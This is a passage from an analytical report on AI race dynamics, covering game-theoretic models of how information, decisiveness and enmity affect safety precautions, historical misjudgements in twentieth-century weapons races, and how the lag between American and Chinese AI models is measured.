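| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk far more than any change in what the two teams know about each other, and with five teams information hardly matters. But when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With capabilities up to 10 and enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

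In the last row of the table, public information is safer than private information even though the best performer always wins. When ability counts for little and the rivals don't much mind losing, the recklessness of weak teams is the larger problem, and openness reduces it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such races and to keep it secret in others. But they add that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which they see as one way to reduce enmity. Secrecy meant to make a race safer could therefore also add risk by making enmity harder to reduce.

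In the model in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), a race is always safest when teams have no information about capabilities. The paper described this condition as close to reality at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know more, so the practical comparison is between private and public information.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

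Research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this with a contest function, a formula that turns a lead in performance into a chance of winning. In their model of two states, a state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

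| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning after dropping all precautions against an equally capable rival that takes them all | Safety level of two rivals who know they are equal (enmity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 99.8% | 1/3 |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% | 1/10 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. When two equal rivals both have the safety level s, one that cuts its own by a small amount h raises its chance of winning by mh/4. Each extra win is worth s, so it gains mhs/4. The cut also makes its AI fail more often in the half of races it would have won anyway, which loses it h/2. The gain equals the loss at s = 2/m, and if m is 2 or less, both rivals take full precautions. When the leader is certain to win, two rivals who know that they are level abandon safety altogether.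 With enough luck in the race, they keep full precautions, because a small cut in safety improves the odds only slightly.

Luck also adds risk, because a reckless follower sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless find that total risk falls in most cases as races become less decisive (lower m). It falls faster with public information, where near-ties cause most of the risk and a lower m quickly makes both sides more careful. With private information, the winner is usually some way ahead, so lowering m hardly changes its odds or its precautions at first.

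They simulated races with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44. Public information was safer than private information below about m = 6 and riskier above it, though this threshold would probably change under other settings. As the table shows, recklessness is already highly rewarded at m = 6, so openness can help even when cutting corners is tempting. At the values they chose, public and private information carry almost the same risk in the model with a certain winner, just under 50 per cent each. At every level of decisiveness, the risk with no information was no higher than with private information.

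With a certain winner, the range of capabilities determines which condition is safer. For two rivals, the risk with public information is e/μ − e²/(3μ²) when μ is at least e. The risk with private information is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) when μ is at least 1 + e. Public information is therefore riskier when

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e).

This formula holds for enmity up to about 0.618. Above that value, the threshold falls below 1 + e, where the private risk is 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + e)]. The threshold is then the solution between e and 1 + e of 2μ³ − 3(1 + e)μ² + 3e(1 + e)μ − e²(1 + e) = 0. It is about 1.44 at an enmity of 0.9 and exactly 1 at an enmity of 1.

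Both the published article by Emery-Xu and colleagues and their 2023 manuscript give the first formula with (1 + e) cubed, which does not follow from the strategies derived in the article. At an enmity of 1, the printed formula gives a threshold of 3, so public information would be safer when capabilities range up to 2. But the risk worked out above is higher with public information (5/12) than with private information (1/3). The crossover near m = 6 comes from simulations, so the misprint need not affect it.

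### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in the early stages of a new field, when researchers don't know which approach will work, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI has features of both. Developers have often improved their models by adding compute, which makes the return on a lead fairly predictable, but an unexpected algorithm could still let a follower jump ahead. A company that comes second can still sell its products, which lowers the stakes between companies more than between governments that expect a decisive strategic advantage.

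In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager offered some evidence that AI was not a very decisive race. Leading laboratories regularly published their results and still spent heavily on safety research, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for rivals who can see that they are close. That evidence is now weaker because laboratories publish much less about their methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution in the summary against putting too much weight on any one model, including their own.

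Beliefs about how decisive a race is may matter as much as how decisive it actually is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state might cut corners on safety because it thinks its rival sees the race as highly decisive, even if it disagrees. Both sides could then race recklessly even if neither thought a small lead would decide the outcome. Publishing test scores would not correct this mistake, because the mistake is about how much the rival thinks a lead matters.

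### Losers can cause disasters too

In the models so far, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But a follower could also cause one, by testing a dangerous system before it is ready or by releasing one after the leader has finished. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. As the loser's weight grows, risk rises in all three information conditions.

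In the worked case with two rivals, enmity of 1, capabilities up to 2 and a certain winner, giving both sides' precautions equal weight in overall safety raises the risk from 0 to 1/2 with no information and from 1/3 to 2/3 with private information. The risk rises mainly because each side now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, as a country does when it cuts its carbon emissions. Overall safety also depends more on the loser, which usually takes fewer precautions. At lower enmity, some weak states become more careful because their choices affect them even if they lose, but this does not reverse the result.

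One argument for openness is that when the gap is wide, public information about capabilities lets the leader relax and take full precautions. But this makes the race safe only if the follower's AI cannot also cause a disaster.

### What a side does when it learns that it is behind

A follower that learns it is far behind may drop out. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, a study of innovation contests by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, shows that such news can also encourage a follower to continue. In its model, two competitors try to complete a two-stage project without knowing at the start whether the first stage is possible. If one completes it, the other learns that it has fallen behind, which is discouraging, but also that the stage is possible, which is encouraging. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much doubt there was that the stage was possible.

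The same two effects could occur in AI. When a developer shows that a new method works, its rivals learn that they are behind and that the method is worth copying. A rival that had thought the method unlikely to work might then invest more. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a demonstration can increase competition in this way.

In Bimpikis and colleagues' model of a contest, two competitors who know that the goal is possible but hear nothing about each other's progress each grow steadily more convinced that the other is ahead of where they started, and may eventually quit. When the goal is in doubt, a competitor that makes no progress and hears of none may conclude that success is impossible. The organiser can therefore get more effort by announcing progress after a delay than by announcing it at once or never. Bimpikis and colleagues want to maximise innovation, so announcements that work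 by their standard could be harmful in a race where haste causes accidents.

A competitor that falls behind may take desperate risks before it gives up. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), each competitor can either advance steadily or gamble on a risky move. The follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead, but before that point it will gamble no matter how low the expected return. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people who played a simplified race. Participants chose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent, but competitive pressure could make it attractive even when they stood to lose from the risk. A laboratory game with small stakes cannot show what a government would do, but it is evidence against the assumption that laggards calmly withdraw.

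Theorists also disagree about how the size of the gap affects risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Eoghan Stafford and others, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If that is right, proof that a hostile rival is far behind might not be reassuring.

### Warnings that a rival does not believe

A developer may want to tell its rival about a danger rather than about its own position. An early warning should help both sides, because a disaster would hurt them both. But a rival that slows down in response loses its place in the race, so the developer has a motive to exaggerate the danger.

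*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing laboratories that each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model produces a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis means that a system stays in a state after the conditions that led to it have changed). The laboratories fear losing their position, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together.

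Suspicion about a rival's motives weakens its warnings. Suppose laboratory B puts the chance of a serious danger in the next generation of models at 10 per cent. An honest rival would issue a warning in 90 per cent of cases where the danger was real and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not, so its warning would raise B's estimate to 50 per cent. If B thinks there is an even chance that the rival would issue a warning whatever its evidence, just to slow B down, the same warning raises B's estimate to only 16 per cent.

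In the ICML model, a laboratory that releases only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in everything it shares, and a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Closely matched laboratories may therefore be the best placed to believe each other's warnings, although they are also the most reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Chinese leaders' suspicion of the American calls for slower development in September 2026 is consistent with the ICML model, but one episode is weak evidence for it.

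Even an accident might not persuade rivals to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes both sides see advanced AI as more dangerous. If the winner of the race takes almost everything, the pressure to finish first remains. If each side also believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, fear of a disaster becomes another reason to win, and the race speeds up. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for example by imposing liability for accidents or requiring the winner to share its gains.

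### Repeated moves

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch a rival and adjust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which advances until it decides to stop for good. The chance of a disaster in any period never falls as the technology advances, and it disappears only when both firms have stopped. At first, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does. Later, each wants to stop if and only if the other does too.

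If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never advances in equilibrium past the point where a firm would stop even if it assumed, too optimistically, that its rival's technology would stay frozen at its current level. The race also always ends in time if news of a stop travels fast enough. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival found out and followed.

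Faster news can also discourage stopping in this model, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. The effect matters most when each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational. It is then possible for both firms to stop immediately when news is slow, impossible when it is somewhat faster, and possible again when it is fast enough.

Here a firm needs to know whether its rival is still developing, which it could learn without finding out how good the rival's models are. Even that is hard to observe when the rival keeps its models internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that rivals can observe new capabilities only after a lag, once a developer has deployed them. A developer that broke an agreed slowdown could use the lag to get ahead before anyone noticed.

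Sharing research goes further than revealing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much each devotes to research would stretch it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public information reveals the lead but doesn't remove it, which is why it can make a close race more dangerous. But a laboratory that published all its findings alone would give up the advantage it was racing for, so it has little reason to do so.

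### Spies, bluffs and attacks

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., a side may lack information, but it knows the range of possible capabilities and never holds a false belief about its rival's actual position. The models are therefore more useful for understanding ignorance than miscalculation.

In the worked case, a false belief about a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 0.5. If both know this, the leader takes full precautions and there is no risk. If the follower bluffs and convinces the leader that its capability is 1.4, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. The follower gains nothing, because it still loses the race.

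Underestimating a rival can make the race safer. Suppose the follower really is at 1.4 and knows the leader's position, but the leader thinks the follower is at 0.5. The leader takes full precautions, and the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.9. The risk is about 10 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if both had known the truth, but the leader loses a race it could have won. A government that fears losing most will therefore prefer to overestimate its rival, although that is the more dangerous error in this example.

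Espionage does not fit the race models easily either. They treat knowing about a rival's capability as separate from acquiring it, but a spy who learns how a rival's AI system works may also bring back the means to copy it. Theft could close a wide gap and create the near-tie that makes public information dangerous.

The models also don't include attacks, so a side that learns it has lost can only accept the result. At an enmity of 1, a follower that is far behind expects a payoff of zero when the leader takes full precautions and succeeds, the same as it would get from a disaster. It therefore has nothing to lose by sabotage or a preventive attack. A wide, visible gap makes an accident least likely in these models, but it may also be when a hostile government would be most tempted to attack.

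## How earlier weapons races were misjudged

Models of races can include a side that does not know its rival's capabilities, but governments in twentieth-century weapons races also held confident beliefs that were false. Many of their secret estimates are now public, so historians can compare what leaders believed with what was true. Some of these false beliefs led governments to start large weapons programmes, and one helped to justify a war. In another case, the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb about four years before the United States expected it to.

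### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared, on little evidence, that Germany would soon turn the discovery into a weapon. In August 1939, at the urging of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project used 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

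Germany had no comparable project. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, German leaders decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The essay adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere, but this story comes mainly from Speer's memoirs and is less certain.

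German secrecy hid this decision as well as it would have hidden a bomb. The Allies learned the truth only as their armies advanced across Europe. The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the front and in Strasbourg in November 1944 found papers showing that German physicists were still at an early stage of reactor research.

The Manhattan Project continued after the discovery that Germany had no bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left in late 1944 after learning this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

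*Are you really in a race?* calls the Manhattan Project a mistake whose main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. That judgement relies on hindsight. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe, so a government that saw only a one in ten chance of it would still have had good reason to build the bomb first. Fear of Germany was no longer a good reason after November 1944, although by then American leaders saw a use for the bomb against Japan.

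Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate how uncertainty about a rival leads a state to put speed before safety, but the historical sketches in their 2023 manuscript need checking. They say Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail, but the remark appeared in Newsweek in 1947, after Roosevelt's death in April 1945. The anthrax leak they date to 1982, in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, happened in 1979. They also cite Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere as an example of a neglected danger, but the project's scientists worked through the problem before the test and found such a disaster very unlikely.

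### The Soviet test of 1949

American officials made the opposite error about the Soviet Union. According to *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014), around the end of the Second World War, intelligence agencies thought a Soviet bomb was most likely in 1953. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

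The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In a memorandum dated 20 September, the CIA still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

The forecasts were wrong partly because American officials thought the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore and industrial skill, and did not know how much its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton also blames organisation. According to Jackson's summary of his argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, Groves had controlled all atomic intelligence on Germany, and nobody had the same authority over intelligence on the Soviet Union. But Groves's own forecast was the worse of the two, which suggests that central control would not have been enough.

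The effects of an underestimate are hard to trace because they are mostly things a government didn't do. Washington relied on its atomic monopoly to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe and gave little priority to developing a hydrogen bomb.

The United States discovered its error through physical evidence that the Soviet Union could not conceal. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet news agency replied that the country had had the secret of the bomb since 1947, which made the forecasts look even more wrong than they were. The evidence had corrected a four-year error within a month. The United States responded to its smaller lead by racing harder, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

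### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. The Soviet Union carried out its first successful ICBM test in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

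In November 1957 a committee advising Eisenhower warned in the secret Gaither Report of a missile gap. Ellsberg, who began working at RAND the following summer, recalled that the Air Force and the CIA were then forecasting several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, and with them the means to retaliate. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

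The Soviet Union deployed only four ICBMs, unprotected and liquid-fuelled, at a single site near Plesetsk. Khrushchev had decided against a crash programme and used talk to hide this weakness.

Evidence against a missile gap accumulated slowly. U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 and found few signs of deployed missiles, but they covered too little territory to rule them out. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he couldn't publish the photographs without admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 election campaign. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, ending the flights. In August, a Corona satellite returned the program's first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

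In June 1961 the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100, and in September they cut the range to between 10 and 25. *Are you really in a race?* follows Ellsberg in attributing the count of four to the June estimate, but four is close to what the Soviet Union had deployed and well below what the agencies then believed.

The United States kept building ICBMs after it learned that it was not behind. It had about 40 at that point and more than 1,000 within six years. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to the belief that the United States was behind, but that belief explains how the build-up began better than how large it became.

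Correcting the error relieved American fears of a first strike, but it may also have pushed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, towards a dangerous gamble. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a Communist Party congress. Nine days later the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. *Are you really in a race?* presents the test as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The speech's link with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is stronger, since many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for the weakness that the Americans had exposed.

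### South Africa's secret bombs

South Africa assembled its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. The first was a simple fission weapon that worked on the same principle as the Hiroshima bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly call it thermonuclear, which would make it a hydrogen bomb.

Other governments suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme but did not know how far it had gone. In August 1977 the Soviet Union spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States, and diplomatic pressure led South Africa to abandon the site. The United States also stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, which refused to open all its facilities to inspectors. No other government knew how many bombs South Africa had built until President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that it had built six and dismantled them. International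 inspectors then checked its records and materials.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast South Africa's secret nuclear programme with Sputnik. They argue that Sputnik's public launch drew the United States into a space race, while secrecy spared South Africa a race with its enemies, among whom they include both superpowers. This inference is weak because the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads and did not need to catch up with a few South African bombs, and South Africa's hostile neighbours lacked the industry to compete. South Africa did keep a small arsenal hidden for over a decade, but an open programme might not have started a race either.

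Secrecy also limited the bombs' usefulness, since a weapon can't deter people who don't know it exists. South African planners intended to reveal the arsenal in stages if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, hoping to frighten Western governments into helping. The plan would have required other governments to believe, during a crisis, a claim that South Africa had denied for years.

### Iraq before 2003

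Iraq hid that it no longer had the weapons others feared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had come much closer to a nuclear bomb than American intelligence had thought. Iraq's nuclear programme then ended, and the government destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons, some of them in secret and without keeping proof. But Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors. Bollfrass notes in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* that this deliberate ambiguity was meant to deter Iran and probably influenced American estimates. Iraq could not direct its bluff at Iran alone, so the uncertainty that might have restrained Iran also alarmed Washington.

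In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An American-led coalition invaded two weeks later. Its search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

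Commentators disagree about how far the estimate caused the war. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes the former CIA officer Paul Pillar, who points out that Democrats in Congress, not the Bush administration, asked for the estimate. Only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before voting on the war. The journalist Gareth Porter thinks the policy climate distorted the estimate, because everyone assumed Iraq had active programmes. If Pillar and Porter are right, a more accurate estimate might not have prevented the invasion, and Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the war, in which a state attacks because it cannot rule out a hidden programme, is at best incomplete.

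### How often the estimates were wrong

Famous errors are a biased sample, because inquiries and journalists investigate failures and largely ignore correct estimates. Montgomery and Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) examined a group of countries instead. An earlier version, presented as *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states that scholars think tried to develop nuclear weapons. In that version, the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly.

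Koch's *Weapons grade* reports Montgomery's 2010 count of nine overestimates among the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The other seven were underestimates or correct. Montgomery thought that existing policy was often to blame, and gave North Korea as an example. In the 1990s, when Washington was negotiating with North Korea, analysts believed that it could make a few plutonium bombs. As relations worsened after 2000, analysts concluded that it also had a uranium enrichment programme, which Montgomery considered dubious. But in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant, so an apparent overestimate can prove correct once more evidence appears.

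Alexander Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cold War archives. He wrote in Good Authority that well over 90 per cent of American and British estimates of nuclear proliferation were correct, compared with about half of those by continental European services. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, which made Iraq a major exception.

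Montgomery and Mount reached one verdict for each country, so one persistent error could outweigh years of sound reports, while Bollfrass scored individual estimates. The period studied also matters, as the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* shows. It scores 199 judgements about whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them, all from American National Intelligence Estimates, which give the agreed view of US intelligence agencies.

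| Period | Judgements that a country would seek nuclear weapons | Of these, wrong | Judgements that it would not | Of these, wrong | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 49% |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 | 87% |

False alarms made up most of the errors in the late 1950s, but missed programmes outnumbered them in the 1960s. The sample excludes another 54 judgements because words such as "might" or "possibly" made them impossible to check.

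Even the better record overstates the agencies' accuracy, because it includes easy cases. The agencies were right every time about Norway, Portugal and Denmark, but in two judgements out of four about France and one out of three about South Africa. The United States and China are both already developing frontier AI, so an analyst estimating the gap between them has no such easy cases to raise the average.

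The analysts were also overconfident. Of the 14 judgements they stated as certainties in 1957 and 1958, six proved correct. In the 1960s, 29 out of 31 did. Officials today are still overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so part of the problem can be fixed quickly.

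### Why the errors took the form they did

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence on Soviet ICBMs as the Americans but made more accurate estimates, because they started from different assumptions. Missing data therefore cannot fully explain the missile gap. The British did worse, however, on shorter-range Soviet missiles.

The American armed services had a stake in how large the Soviet missile force was judged to be. The Air Force ran the country's bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was a reason to give it more money. In the June 1961 estimate, it put the number of Soviet launchers higher than the other agencies did, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, thought there were only a few. All of them had access to the same photographs. This does not prove that anyone was dishonest, since an officer who spends a career planning for a surprise attack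 may sincerely see signs of one.

Worst-case reasoning also led to overestimates. Suppose analysts think that a rival has between 10 and 100 missiles, and most probably 20. A commander who has to survive any attack sensibly prepares for 100. If political leaders hear only that figure, they come to believe that the rival has 100. The rival sees the preparations and may build more missiles. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American estimators almost never recognised that Soviet programmes might partly be a reaction to American ones.

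When analysts lacked information about a rival's plans, they inferred them from its capabilities. They knew that the Soviet Union had a working missile and the factories to produce it, and they assumed that it would build as many as it could. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) describes how American analysts also tended to attribute their own reasoning to Soviet leaders. Germany in 1942 and the Soviet Union in 1958 could each have attempted a large programme but chose not to, and even an accurate estimate of capacity could not have revealed those choices.

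The same problem can also produce underestimates. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. American, British and West German analysts knew about the reactor but assumed that India would not use foreign-supplied technology for an explosion. British analysts had written that India might evade the restrictions on its Canadian reactors, but deleted this before sharing the assessment with allies. An American post-mortem found that intelligence collectors generally assumed that someone else was responsible for getting hard evidence of India's intentions.

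After missing India's nuclear test, American agencies became too quick to expect an Indian arsenal. In October 1974 they thought India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons and might already be doing so, but it did not decide on an arsenal until 1989. The agencies may have overcorrected in the same way over Iraq, whose weapons programs they underestimated before 1991 and overestimated in 2002. Overcorrection in the other direction could also partly explain what followed the missile gap. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States underestimated Soviet missile deployments for far longer than it had feared a gap.

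Expecting a race can distort an estimate. Bollfrass compared the three countries' assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Analysts overestimated India partly because they expected it to race China and Pakistan, but he found no such effect for Argentina, whose rivalry with Brazil was mostly about prestige. Two countries make a small sample, but American and Chinese analysts could make the same mistake, because they start by assuming the other side is racing.

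### Counting missiles and judging algorithms

Governments corrected these errors with physical evidence or access to a rival's records. The equivalents for AI are mostly weaker:

| Case | How the truth came out | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Allied forces captured papers and physicists | Documents or staff from a rival's laboratory |
| Soviet bomb | An aircraft collected radioactive dust | The public release of a model; an internal model leaves no such trace |
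| Soviet missiles | Satellites photographed launch sites | Photographs of data centres, which show their size but not what runs in them |
| South African bombs | The government confessed and opened its records | A developer that publishes its training records and lets outsiders check them |
| Iraqi weapons | Occupying forces searched the country | None that could prove a model does not exist |

Soviet ICBMs were easy to identify in satellite images because they were large and stood at fixed sites, and launchers have no civilian use except putting satellites into orbit. Nuclear plants were harder to judge. In the early 1980s, according to a former Argentine official quoted by Bollfrass, satellite images of an undeclared uranium enrichment plant led an American embassy official to ask for a visit. The Argentines camouflaged everything and kept him from talking to anyone, and he left without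 learning what the building was for. Foreign analysts have the same difficulty with photographs of data centres.

Satellites did not produce the general improvement in American estimates of nuclear intentions, either. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, the improvement is greatest for countries such as West Germany and Japan, which Corona satellites were not watching for nuclear activity. Corona did photograph the Chinese and Israeli programmes, but estimates became more accurate for China and less accurate for Israel. The appendix also finds that neither changes in personnel nor changes in political priorities explain the improvement well. The paper favours the explanation that analysts learned from earlier errors. Such learning takes time and clear outcomes, such as a bomb test, and analysts of a rival's internal AI models have little of either.

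AI also resembles the nuclear programmes that analysts estimated least accurately. Bollfrass found that estimates were worse for programmes that were large and complex, or that also produced electricity, and that collecting more information did not seem to fix this. Inspections of civilian plants, which have no equivalent in AI, did help, even when inspectors checked only declared material, because their presence made secret work harder to hide.

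AI is easier to judge than missiles were in one respect, because analysts can test a rival's released models. American officials had no Soviet ICBMs to test, and in 1961 the agencies' joint estimate was more than ten times the true number. Testing makes an overestimate that large less likely for released models than for internal ones. The missile gap comparison therefore fits today's AI race best where a rival's best work stays unreleased.

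The larger difference between these races and an AI race is the time available to correct a mistake. The Alsos mission learned the truth about Germany's bomb program 29 months after Germany decided against a full-scale effort, and belief in the missile gap lasted nearly four years. These delays were tolerable partly because a government that overbuilt had time to discover its mistake before acting on it in war. If a lead of a few months in AI is as valuable as some governments believe, they may act on a mistaken estimate before the evidence that corrects it arrives.

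## Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI, and how they have erred

Analysts who compare American and Chinese AI usually express the gap as a lag in months. They test a Chinese model, find the American model that did about as well, and count the months between their releases. A lag of six months means China's best model in June is roughly as good as America's best of the previous December. Officials and companies quote these numbers when they argue about chip exports or safety rules, but they seldom mention the choices behind them.

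### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese firm Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag depends on which model the analyst compares it with. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the lag nearly seven months.

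The blogger scaling01 describes the same three options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers smooth trend lines, because models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have equal scores.

Epoch AI's main estimate of how far open models trail closed ones allows for chance. Its scores are uncertain by several points, so it randomly redraws the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If an open model beats an older closed one in at least 5 per cent of these draws, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. By this rule, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The same results give a lag of six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores over the period was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen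 by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is for the gap between open and closed models, which isn't quite the gap between China and America. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has published open ones. When Epoch compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

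All these lags measure how long ago the leading models reached the level that the trailing models have now. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, with closed models on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag did not show how long Z.ai would need to reach 60.

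### Which tests to use

The estimated gap can depend more on the choice of tests than on how the gap is calculated. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. CAISI found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 was about level with American models two months older. On CAISI's own set of tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months older.

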